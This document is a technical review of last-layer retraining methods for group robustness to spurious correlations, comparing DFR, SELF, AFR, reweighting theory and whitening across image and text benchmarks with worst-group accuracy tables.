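On CelebA, where a model can learn much more from a few hundred photographs, the corresponding figures are 77.8% and 84.4%, a gap of only 6.6 points. Training from scratch on the balanced set even beats a refit on frozen ImageNet features, which reaches 73.1%.

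On CelebA, last-layer retraining scores 88.3% with ERM training and 73.1% without it. Both refits use the same kind of balanced set and the same procedure, and only the features differ. The 15.2-point gain must therefore come from ERM training on the biased photographs, not from the balanced set.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether retraining more than the last layer would help. They took a network trained on the benchmark, reset different parts of it, and retrained those parts on balanced validation data.

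| Layers retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last residual block | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers | 35.6 | 77.8 |

As more layers are retrained on the balanced set, accuracy stays level at first and then falls, especially on Waterbirds. This suggests that the balanced set is not an important source of features, since accuracy should otherwise rise. Retraining each additional layer probably replaces something the network learned from a larger dataset with something fitted to a few hundred images. The table doesn't show that the last-layer features are the best available, because earlier layers might hold useful information that retraining on a larger balanced set could extract.

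The balanced set probably helps mainly because background or gender no longer predicts the label in it. This agrees with Hill and colleagues' finding that group balance matters most in a refit.

### Larger image models

The CelebA result suggests that pretraining matters little for the ResNet-50 when the benchmark has plenty of data, but this does not hold for other networks. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 image networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, covering a wide range of architectures and pretraining data, and refitted the last layer of each.

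Their best results came from ConvNext Large, a convolutional network from 2022. Its makers pretrained it first on ImageNet-22k, which has roughly 22,000 classes, and then on the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet. After ERM training on each benchmark and a refit, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, about four points above the ResNet-50 on each. On Waterbirds, it had already reached 88.9% before the refit.

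Izmailov and colleagues also refitted the last layer of the pretrained networks before any training on the benchmark. A ConvNext Large pretrained only on ImageNet-22k scored 94.0% on Waterbirds before that training and 94.3% after it, so the benchmark's training images added almost nothing. Many of the Waterbirds species are classes in ImageNet-22k, so in a sense the network had already trained on a harder version of the task, with labels. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. Waterbirds is the standard example in this literature, which makes the limitation serious.

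On CelebA, the larger ConvNext XLarge reached 88.3% without any training on CelebA, matching the refitted ResNet-50 that had been trained on it, so one network can already have features that another has to learn from the benchmark. The best network trained on CelebA scored 92.2%, so training on the benchmark can still help, but by much less than the 15 points it added for the ResNet-50.

The satellite images and chest X-rays in their study look less like ImageNet photographs, and pretraining alone was less adequate for them. Training on the benchmark improved performance after last-layer refitting for every network they tested. But pretraining still mattered for the satellite images, where a ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive.

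Better pretraining improved networks' features without reliably correcting their last-layer weights. On Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images, networks with higher mean accuracy after ERM training also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. This relationship was roughly linear, but it was looser before refitting. On CelebA, the best worst-group accuracy with an original last layer was only 51%, from a ResNet-101 whose mean accuracy was below that of ConvNext XLarge.

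#### Frozen features in 2026

Recent studies often use features that were not trained on the benchmark. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) used frozen features from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained on images without labels. It compared a last layer fitted without group labels to one fitted by DFR. The worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in percent, were as follows.

| DINOv2 model | Parameters | Without group labels | DFR |
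|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 72.7 | 90.4 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | – | 94.0 |
| ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 92.8 | 96.4 |

The DFR scores replicate the ConvNext finding with a model pretrained without labels. Although the DINOv2 feature extractors were never trained on Waterbirds, the smallest model comes within 2.5 points of the fully trained ResNet-50, and the larger ones beat it. The benefit of balancing shrinks as the model grows, from 17.7 points for the smallest model to 3.6 for the largest. With good enough features, even a last layer fitted without group labels relies mostly on the bird.

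That pattern may not hold for other tasks, and frozen features that are nearly sufficient for Waterbirds can be inadequate elsewhere. On a benchmark of cats and dogs in varied surroundings, the largest model reached only 74.2% with DFR, slightly less than the 76.8% it reached without group labels.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* lets us compare kinds of pretraining because it fitted last layers in five ways on each of several frozen feature extractors. The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy among the five, in percent.

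| Feature extractor | Training of the extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B | images without labels | 94.9 | 84.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B | images matched with text | 83.8 | 90.5 |
| ViT-B | labeled ImageNet images | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| ResNet-50 | labeled ImageNet images, then ERM on the benchmark | 81.2 | 85.1 |

DINOv2 is the best of these on Waterbirds and the worst on CelebA, while CLIP leads on CelebA and trails the other two transformers on Waterbirds. Different kinds of pretraining therefore favor different features. CLIP may do well on CelebA because the text accompanying photographs sometimes describes people's appearance, though the study did not test this. Rammohan and colleagues note that self-supervised models tend to focus on the main object in the foreground. This suits a bird task, but they name CelebA as a case where this default focus is not relevant to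 the task.

The ResNet-50 in the table is a weak baseline because it came from a short training run and scored well below published results, so its scores are not good evidence that training on the benchmark makes features worse. But the CelebA column confirms that several modern extractors support good hair-color classification without being trained on the benchmark.

### Gender becomes harder to decode

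Training on a benchmark could also change how well the features represent the *spurious* feature. Izmailov and colleagues measured this before and after ERM training by fitting a new last layer to predict the spurious feature (gender in CelebA, background in Waterbirds) instead of the label.

On CelebA, gender became harder to decode during training in many of the networks. This is surprising, since ERM networks do badly on blond men and seem to rely on gender. One possible explanation is that a pretrained network represents many aspects of a face, and training on hair color keeps only as much gender information as helps with that task. There was no consistent trend on Waterbirds or the satellite images.

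*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* reports figures that fit this finding. It measured how well a linear classifier could recover gender by the probability that the classifier ranks a random man above a random woman, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three transformers with no CelebA training scored between 0.993 and 0.999, and the ResNet-50 trained on CelebA scored 0.962. The ResNet-50 also has a different architecture, so training is only one possible reason for its lower score. Its score is still very high, so ERM training may make gender slightly harder to recover but does not come close to removing it.

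A loss of information about gender complicates the CelebA control. ERM training improves the refit by 15.2 points, but some of this gain could in principle come from weaker gender features rather than better hair-color features. Each balanced subset has only 728 photographs, so a refit cannot cancel the influence of gender exactly, and features that carry less information about gender should lead to fewer mistakes. This effect is probably small, because when Deng and colleagues used their alignment penalty to make gender harder to decode, the balanced refit improved by no more than the variation between runs. Most of the 15 points therefore probably come from better hair-color features.

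Izmailov and colleagues found that erasing random rectangles from the Waterbirds training images lowered accuracy after the last layer was refitted. They suggest that this erasing pushes the network toward the background, because a rectangle can hide a whole bird but seldom a whole background. As support, they report that the background could be decoded with 91.8% worst-group accuracy after this training and 91.4% after training without augmentation. The second figure has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the 0.4-point difference is not evidence of a better background feature.

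### Text models

On MultiNLI, last-layer retraining worked well only when BERT had been both pretrained and trained on the benchmark. Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of a pretrained BERT before any other training on MultiNLI and got a worst-group accuracy of 37.4%, hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. When they instead trained BERT on MultiNLI from random weights and then refitted the last layer, they got 45.4%. With both pretraining and training on MultiNLI, they got 73.8%.

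The combined gain over guessing is far larger than the sum of the two separate gains, so neither stage should get credit for the whole feature. Presumably, BERT learns what words and sentences mean during pretraining, then learns from MultiNLI to represent the relation between two sentences in a form that a linear layer can use. The choice of pretraining text made less difference, since a BERT pretrained on multilingual Wikipedia reached 72.0%.

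The same appendix covers larger and newer text models. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT, and both come in a base and a large size. All figures are worst-group accuracies in percent. The last two columns are for predicting whether the second sentence contains a negation word.

| Model | Label, refitted before training | Label, original last layer after training | Label, refitted after training | Negation, before training | Negation, after training |
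|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 83.6 |
| BERT-Large | 34.4 | 70.6 | 76.6 | 57.6 | 81.0 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 66.4 | 68.3 |

Training on MultiNLI raises the refitted accuracy of every model by at least 23 points. MultiNLI, unlike Waterbirds, therefore still measures feature learning during training, even with the strongest model in the table. Better pretraining also helps a great deal, with DeBERTa-Large scoring 11 points higher than BERT-Base after refitting. This difference is much larger than any that Izmailov and colleagues found between ERM and Group DRO features.

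As on Waterbirds, refitting the last layer helps better pretrained models less because there is less to correct. It adds 7.7 points to BERT-Base and 6.0 to BERT-Large, but only 1.9 to DeBERTa-Base and 3.6 to DeBERTa-Large.

In the negation columns, the spurious feature becomes easier to decode with training, unlike gender in CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues call the increase significant for all four models, which overstates the 1.9-point increase for DeBERTa-Large. Training probably strengthens the negation feature because negation is part of what makes one sentence contradict another. The BERT trained from random weights has the highest figure, 94.9%. It was very good at detecting negation words but poor at the task itself, much like the Waterbirds network that had learned little except the background.

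These models are small by current standards. DeBERTa-Large has a few hundred million parameters, and Holstege and colleagues, writing in September 2026, used no text model larger than DeBERTa-v3-base. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) studies much larger Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but it compares methods of further training and does not refit a last layer. Size alone did not reliably make those models robust. After supervised fine-tuning on one instruction-following task with a spurious ratio of 90%, the 70-billion-parameter model had 31.4% accuracy and the 3-billion-parameter model had 33.8%.

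There appears to be no published test of last-layer retraining on a large generative language model with controls for pretraining. The image results suggest that pretraining would supply even more of the core features in such a model, and that retraining the last layer would therefore be weaker evidence of what the model had learned from the biased data.

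## Refitting with few or no group labels

A refit uses information from both the frozen features and the reweighting set. One can separate the two by keeping the features and the held-out examples fixed and changing only how often the refit samples each kind of example. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) does this, with half of each validation set as held-out data. These are the worst-group accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

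| How the refit draws examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they occur | 88.0 | 41.9 | 64.6 |
| Each class equally often | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 |
| Each group equally often | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 |

On CelebA, last layers fitted to the same features reach worst-group accuracies from 41.9% to 87.0%. The lower figure is no better than the 44.1% that ordinary ERM reached without a refit. Hair color was linearly decodable all along, but a last layer fitted to an ordinary mix of photographs did not learn the weights that decode it for blond men. The whole 45-point gain therefore depends on information in the reweighting set. On MultiNLI, the corresponding gain is 6.2 points.

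Group labels are expensive to collect, and often nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious. Several methods therefore try to get most of this gain without group labels.

### Balancing only the classes

Class-balanced retraining needs only class labels because it balances the data by class, whereas DFR balances it by group. LaBonte and colleagues also fixed the settings in advance, so they needed no group labels for tuning either.

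The effect of balancing the classes varies widely across the three benchmarks. It changes nothing on MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced. On Waterbirds it matches DFR, but only because the validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so balancing the two classes also gives each of the four groups a quarter of the draws. The refit itself needs no group labels, but it relies on a validation set that was built using them.

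On CelebA, class balancing raises the share of blond people in the sample from about 15% to 50%. Blond men still make up only 3% of the sample, yet class balancing recovers about 70% of the gain from group balancing. A likely reason is that a classifier fitted mostly to people who are not blond predicts "not blond" when uncertain, and it is most often uncertain about blond men. Balancing the classes removes that bias but does much less about the link between gender and hair color, which probably accounts for most of the remaining 13-point gap.

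LaBonte and colleagues also measured how many minority examples a refit needs. They started from a group-balanced set and replaced examples of the worst group with others from the same class. When they kept a quarter of the worst group, for example, the CelebA set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women instead of 92 of each. Averaged over the three benchmarks and CivilComments, keeping a quarter achieved 67% of the full gain over ERM. Some of this gain comes from class balance, which the procedure kept throughout.

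### SELF: choosing examples on which two models disagree

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), from the same paper, tries to find minority examples without knowing the groups. The version that worked best overall has four steps:

1. Train the network with ERM and save a copy from early in training.
2. Run both versions on the held-out examples and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ.
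3. Select the $n$ examples with the largest differences and obtain class labels for those alone.
4. Continue training the old last layer on the selected examples, drawing each class equally often.

The toy case with two features shows why disagreement might pick out minority examples. Suppose the finished network weights the core and spurious features $(1, 2)$ and the early copy weights them $(0.5, 2.5)$. A majority example $(1, 1)$ scores 3 in both. A minority example $(1, -1)$ scores $-1$ in the finished network and $-2$ in the early copy, so the scores differ only on the minority example.

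LaBonte and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. If both versions have the same features and the same total weight on core and spurious features, disagreement is greater on minority examples than on comparable majority ones, regardless of which version relies more on the spurious feature. This is an advantage over methods that look for the early version's mistakes. Those methods assume that the early version does worse on the minority, but on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training.

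SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI, close to the group-balanced refit on all but CelebA. It used less than 3% of the held-out class labels, sometimes as few as 20 labels. However, it needs group labels to choose $n$ and other settings. The main results used half the validation set for this, but accuracy held up well with 1% of those labels, or 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA.

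It is less clear that selecting examples by disagreement explains SELF's success. Picking the $n$ examples at random gave 80.2% on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which is better than class-balanced retraining on the entire held-out set. Part of SELF's success may therefore come from slightly adjusting the old weights and using group labels to select the best adjustment. On MultiNLI, random selection did clearly worse, at 65.0%.

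The measure of disagreement also matters more than LaBonte and colleagues suggest. Their main experiments use KL divergence, but their proof uses total variation distance, another way to compare two sets of probabilities. With total variation distance, accuracy fell to 72.9% on CelebA and 66.3% on MultiNLI. They call the method robust to this choice, though they acknowledge the worse result on CelebA.

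On MultiNLI, a variant that selects the examples with the highest loss reached 72.2%, or 73.3% when it used the early copy's losses to select them. Both figures are above the group-balanced refit's 70.8%, yet the refitted layers got almost none of the selected examples right. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that a network cannot fit such examples without changing its features. If so, the features represent some sentence pairs too poorly for any last layer to classify them correctly. But this is weak evidence about what the features lack, because the examples with the highest loss probably include mislabeled ones and the tuning favored worst-group accuracy over a close fit.

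### AFR: weighting examples by the network's errors

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keep all the held-out examples and give more weight to those that the ERM network gets wrong. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains the network with ERM on 80% of the training set and refits the last layer on the other 20%. Each example $i$ in the second part gets the weight

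$$\mu_i \;\propto\; \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The constant $\gamma \ge 0$ sets how strongly errors count. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

When $\gamma = 4.4$, an example's exponential factor is $e^{-3.96} \approx 0.019$ if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and $e^{-0.44} \approx 0.644$ if it gives a probability of 0.1. If both examples are from the same class, the 0.1 example therefore gets about 34 times as much weight. When $\gamma = 0$, the factor is always 1, so only the class weights remain and AFR becomes a form of class-balanced retraining.

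The weights would carry little information on the first 80% of the data, because the trained network correctly classifies nearly all of those examples, including those from minority groups. On held-out examples, it fails mostly on minority groups. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues found that $\gamma = 4.4$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. Without weighting, their shares would be about 73%, 4%, 1% and 22%.

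AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 73.4% on MultiNLI. The next table compares the methods and the labels they require. It uses LaBonte and colleagues' own DFR run as the reference for their two methods, and the original DFR results as the reference for AFR.

| Method | Labels used for fitting | Group labels used for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
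| Class-balanced retraining | class | none | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 |
| SELF | class, for selected examples | validation | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 |
| DFR, LaBonte and colleagues' run | group | validation | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 |
| AFR | class | validation | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| DFR, original | group | validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

Class-balanced retraining and SELF have an advantage in the Waterbirds column because they used the validation images, which are better balanced than the training set. AFR's 90.4% is more impressive because it refit on only a fifth of the skewed training set, with about 11 waterbirds on land.

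AFR still needs group-labeled validation data to choose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ and to decide when to stop fitting, but on Waterbirds, five group-labeled images were enough for nearly the full improvement. DFR fitted to five images did worse than ERM. Tuning two numbers takes far less data than fitting 2,048 weights. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR once more labels were available.

#### Why errors are not enough on CelebA

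The gap on CelebA arises because weighting by errors gives blond women much more total weight than blond men. Blond women have the second-lowest accuracy of the groups, and Qiu and colleagues note that there are 14 times as many of them as blond men. A small $\gamma$ gave blond men too little influence, while a larger one improved accuracy for both blond groups but reduced it for people who were not blond.

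A different formula would not solve this. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose weights that balance the groups as closely as possible, given only the ERM network's predictions and the true class, but it could not balance them either. When they instead weighted the same held-out photographs by true group size, with the same features, worst-group accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The four-point gain therefore came from using the gender labels.

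Keeping the features fixed may also limit how well a method performs without group labels. Correct-N-Contrast, which uses the first network's errors to train an entire second network, reached 88.8% on CelebA in the published results listed by Qiu and colleagues. It took several times as long to train.

### The "free lunch" and its re-examination

LaBonte and colleagues' most surprising claim is that refitting helps even when the held-out data is as imbalanced as the training data. They compared a network trained on the whole training set with class-balanced ERM to one trained on 95% of that set, whose last layer they then refitted on the remaining 5%, again with balanced classes. The second procedure uses no extra data or labels, so they called its advantage a "free lunch". Worst-group accuracies in percent were as follows.

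| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the whole training set | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| The same, then a refit on the same data | 71.0 | 66.9 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| ERM on one part, refit on the other | 77.4 | 73.0 | 77.9 | 63.0 |

The gains on the first three datasets disappear when the refit reuses the training examples, so holding data out seems to matter. LaBonte and colleagues could not explain why. For the last row, they chose the best of four splits by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, so those figures may be slightly too high.

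In a paper posted in December 2025, Hill and colleagues, who include two of the three original researchers, tried to explain the effect. They initially hypothesized that neural collapse during ERM biases the last layer toward the majority groups. Under the same hypothesis, held-out features would not collapse, and gradient descent on them would approach the maximum-margin classifier, which theory links to good worst-group accuracy under some conditions.

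The results supported neither part, since the features showed no clear collapse and the refitted layers approached the maximum-margin solution very slowly. The smallest margin in a group also predicted that group's accuracy poorly, with a correlation below 0.3 for every group on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

The remaining factor was group balance, which had determined whether refitting helped when Hill and colleagues varied the group ratios. They also compared ERM on all the data with ERM followed by a refit, using the benchmarks' natural proportions and no class balancing at either stage. The refit tied with ERM or did worse on all four datasets. LaBonte and colleagues' earlier results were consistent with this, as their refit without balancing scored 41.9% on CelebA.

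Hill and colleagues attribute much of the gain from refitting without group labels to a weak baseline. The original experiments balanced the classes during ERM by sampling rare classes more often, which can seriously harm the training of a whole network on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting a linear layer on fixed features doesn't have this problem, so it can recover roughly the accuracy that ERM would have had with a better class-balancing method, such as discarding examples of the common class on CelebA.

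For Waterbirds, they point out that the usual class-balanced refit uses the better-balanced validation set. That cannot explain the rise from 72.6% to 77.4% in the table, because those results use only training images. But ERM's standard deviation was 3.2 points, and a 5% split contains only about three waterbirds on land, so the gain may well be noise.

On MultiNLI, plain ERM beat every class-balanced refit that Hill and colleagues tried. The classes were already balanced, and the extra data was more useful for training the whole network than for refitting the last layer. In a few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments, a refit beat every version of ERM by more than a standard deviation. These exceptions are hard to interpret with three runs per method, though the choice of held-out examples may partly explain them.

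The better-controlled results in the re-examination give no general support for the idea that a network's features favor the core feature by themselves. The features would have seemed to do so if fitting a fresh last layer to unseen, equally biased examples had corrected the network.

### Why equal group weights may not be best

Hill and colleagues suggest that DFR is probably an upper limit for refits that use no group labels. It is hard to see this as a strict limit, because SELF reaches 73.3% on MultiNLI and DFR reaches 70.8% in the same paper. The suggestion depends on equal-sized groups being about the best possible mix, which they may not be when data is limited.

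#### When minority examples should count for less

Giving a few examples a lot of weight makes the fitted layer depend on their peculiarities. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, work out the consequences for a simple regression with two groups that differ only by a constant $\Delta$. Let the minority group have share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the training data and $p_{\text{te}}$ of the test data. With $n$ examples, $d$ features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the share of the total weight that minimizes expected test error is approximately

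$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{te}} + \eta\, p_{\text{tr}}}{1 + \eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\, \Delta^2\, p_{\text{tr}}(1 - p_{\text{tr}})}.$$

The best weight for the minority lies between its share of the training data and its share of the test data. Suppose the minority is 10% of the training data and 50% of the test data, there are nine features, and $\sigma^2$ and $\Delta$ are both 1. With 1,000 examples, the minority should get 46% of the weight. With 100 examples, it should get 29%, because the harm from relying on ten noisy examples offsets much of the benefit of matching the test data.

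The same paper proposes learning the group weights. The method fits a last layer with initial group weights, measures the loss on separate data, and adjusts the group weights to reduce that loss. This generally improved worst-group accuracy for existing refitting methods, especially when the dataset or the minority groups were small.

#### When they should count for more

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, reach the opposite conclusion for a different goal. They study two classes instead of groups and minimize the error of the worse class. Let $\pi$ be the share of the rare class and $\delta = d/n$ the number of features per example. For a squared loss and idealized bell-shaped data, the best weight on a rare example relative to a common one is

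$$\tilde\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

The first term is the usual correction, which makes the two classes count equally. The second adds weight when data is scarce. When the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 but the best weight is 7. If $\delta$ is $2\pi$ or more, no finite weight equalizes the errors.

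A plausible reason is that the layer partly memorizes the examples with the most weight. Once it fits them, they stop moving the decision boundary toward the right place for new rare-class examples, so they need extra weight to have the intended effect.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on CelebA with straight hair as the rare class, at 21% of the photographs. They set $d = 3$ because about three directions in the feature space carried nearly all the variance. The formula then gives a weight of 5.3 instead of the usual 3.8 for a refit on 20 photographs, and the larger weight reduced the error of the worse class. With 1,000 photographs the two weights are almost the same. These experiments had class imbalance but no spurious feature, so they don't establish the best weights for a benchmark like Waterbirds.

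The two results are compatible. Holstege and colleagues minimize average error on a chosen test mix, while Stromberg and colleagues minimize the larger of two error rates. In both analyses, the simple inverse-frequency weights become optimal as the number of examples grows, but they can be far from optimal when a refit has only a few hundred.

#### Learning the weights for MultiNLI

Theory therefore doesn't settle which direction is right for a given benchmark, but the weights can be learned. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use group-labeled examples as a target instead of fitting the last layer to them. The layer itself is fitted to held-out examples without group labels, each with its own weight. After each fit, the method estimates how a little more weight on example $i$ would change the loss on the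 target groups:

$$-\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i .$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, $\nabla L_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the target loss, and $H$ describes the curvature of the weighted refitting loss. A negative value means more weight on the example would reduce the target loss. The method therefore raises the example's weight, giving most attention to the groups with the highest error, and then refits the layer. The value is exact and takes fairly little compute for one linear layer with an L2 penalty, but computing it for a whole network would take far more.

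Qiao and colleagues report an average gain of 1.0 point in worst-group accuracy over the best earlier method with the same number of group labels, so more careful weighting adds little on average. MultiNLI is the notable exception to equal weighting. Hill and colleagues cite Qiao and colleagues for the finding that majority examples should outnumber minority ones on that dataset.

### Whitening the features

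The features a refit relies on depend partly on how the examples are weighted. They also depend on linear classifiers' tendency to rely on high-variance directions, which helps explain how ERM can give good features bad weights.

If a spurious feature takes values near $\pm 5$ and a core feature takes values near $\pm 1$, the layer needs a weight of 0.2 on the spurious feature or 1 on the core feature to change the score by 1. An L2 penalty squares each weight, so the penalty is 0.04 for using the spurious feature and 1 for using the core feature, which is 25 times as large.

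Whitening gives all feature directions the same variance, so a penalty on weight size no longer favors high-variance directions. It centers the features, rotates them into uncorrelated directions, and divides each direction by its standard deviation. Standardizing each feature separately is not enough, because 100 features that all track the background can each have unit variance and still together form a direction with a variance of 100.

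In their September 2026 paper on whitening, Holstege and colleagues analyze simulated data much like this example. The spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and has five times the scale of the core feature. When noise features outnumber examples, their large-sample formula gives the core feature about 46 times as much influence as the spurious one after whitening. Without whitening, the classifier relied much more heavily on the spurious feature.

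With 2,048 features and a few thousand images, some directions have almost no measured variance, so whitening divides them by a tiny number and greatly amplifies their noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore apply a statistical correction to the estimated variances before dividing.

They tested whitening on the benchmarks without using any group labels. They fitted a class-balanced logistic regression to the training features and chose the penalty by class-balanced accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over leaving the features unchanged and by 23.6 points over standardizing them. It also improved results significantly on CelebA. The results were similar with a newer image model, except that standardizing did as well as whitening on CelebA.

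On MultiNLI, whitening shifted the classifier toward directions with less variance, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Whitening works when the spurious feature has high variance, which need not be the case. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature in this sense. The newer text model they tested, DeBERTa-v3-base, did much better than BERT with or without whitening, so better features helped far more here than changing how the last layer used them.

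Adding whitening to DFR and AFR improved both on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. DFR's gain on Waterbirds is probably due partly to Holstege and colleagues' validation set, which has the same imbalance as the training set, with 13 waterbirds on land instead of the usual 133. A group-balanced subset then has at most 52 images, and with so few examples the classifier's inductive bias matters more.

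### What the features cannot settle

In the 4,555 Waterbirds training images where bird and background match, the labels "waterbird" and "water background" coincide. These images alone therefore can't determine whether a last layer should predict the bird or the background. Kirichenko and colleagues' reversed task, which uses the background as the label, would give these images the same labels. Whether a feature is "core" or "spurious" depends on the task, so it can't be determined from the feature vector.

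The features alone don't determine whether a refit layer will rely on the core feature or the spurious one, so a refit needs some other source of information. AFR and SELF get it mainly from a small number of correctly labeled minority examples, along with a group-labeled validation set used to choose settings. Whitening relies on an assumption about variance, which helped on the image benchmarks but did little for MultiNLI. A successful DFR refit is therefore good evidence that the core feature was available to a linear layer, but the layer used that feature because the groups were balanced. On CelebA, balancing the groups made the difference between 41.9% and 87.0%.

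## Where refitting falls short

Refitting the last layer on balanced data did poorly on Waterbirds when the model had not been pretrained, and on images that stacked a vehicle with a digit that always matched the label. It also trailed Group DRO on MultiNLI.

Refitting may fall short because the core feature is absent from the feature vector, or because it is present in a form that a linear layer can't read. A good linear layer may also exist, but the refit failed to find it because it had too little data, too strong a regularization penalty or the wrong mix of groups. Only an absent or unreadable feature counts against the claim that the network had already learned the core feature.

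When a single refit performs poorly, its accuracy doesn't show why. If a second refit does better on the same frozen features, the first failed to use some of the information in them, as probably happened on MultiNLI. Distinguishing a feature that is absent from one that a linear layer can't read requires training a nonlinear decoder or examining earlier layers, and the Waterbirds control without pretraining does neither.

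### When one number mixes two signals

The earlier toy case kept the core and spurious features in separate numbers. Suppose instead that the extractor outputs only a mixture of them,

$$h = c + 2s,$$

where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ is the spurious feature. Each is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label equals $c$. Researchers call a feature like $h$ entangled.

| Core $c$ | Spurious $s$ | Label | $h = c + 2s$ | $h - 2s$ |
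|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

As $h$ increases, the labels run negative, positive, negative, positive. A linear layer with one input can only choose a threshold and which side of it counts as positive, so it gets at least one group entirely wrong. A decoder with three thresholds would classify every example correctly, so the core feature is present but not linearly decodable.

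If the extractor also outputs a second feature equal to $s$, a last layer with weights of 1 and −2 computes $h - 2s = c$ and classifies every group correctly, even though neither input is a pure core feature. Entangled features therefore make a refit fail only if no other feature can cancel the spurious part, or if the refit doesn't learn to cancel it.

The cancellation needn't be exact. With weights of 1 and −1.5, the score is $c + 0.5s$, which still has the right sign in all four groups, but with weights of 1 and −0.5 it is $c + 1.5s$, which has the wrong sign in both minority groups.

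A penalty on the weights makes it harder to cancel the spurious signal. On balanced data $h$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}$, so with the standardized features that DFR uses, exact cancelling takes weights of about 2.2 and −2. Their absolute values add up to 4.2, whereas a pure core feature would give the same score with a weight of 1. Cancelling also doubles any noise in the second feature, because if that feature is $s + \varepsilon$ instead of $s$, the layer computes $c - 2\varepsilon$. A refit on a few hundred images may then do better by leaving some of the spurious signal in.

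### Skin lesions with colored patches

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* looks for entangled features in a medical task, classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign images, and none of the malignant ones, show a colored patch stuck to the skin. To fill the empty group, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then ran DFR on a pretrained ResNet-50, with 60 validation images available per group. These are the test accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs.

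| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The study reports that refitting raises worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group with the lowest accuracy under ERM. After refitting, the group with the lowest accuracy is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. Worst-group accuracy as usually defined therefore rises by 13 points rather than 21.

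Much of the change looks like a shift in accuracy between the classes. Only 12% of the training images are malignant, so balancing the classes alone should raise accuracy on malignant images, as with blond hair in CelebA. On images without patches, the average of the two class accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

The patch also seems to have done less harm than expected. If the ERM network had relied heavily on the patch to predict a benign lesion, pasting patches onto malignant images should have lowered accuracy on them, but accuracy was about the same with and without patches. After the refit, accuracy on malignant images was 13 points higher with a pasted patch, possibly because the new layer learned to recognize the pasting. Every patch on a malignant image is pasted, while those on benign images are real.

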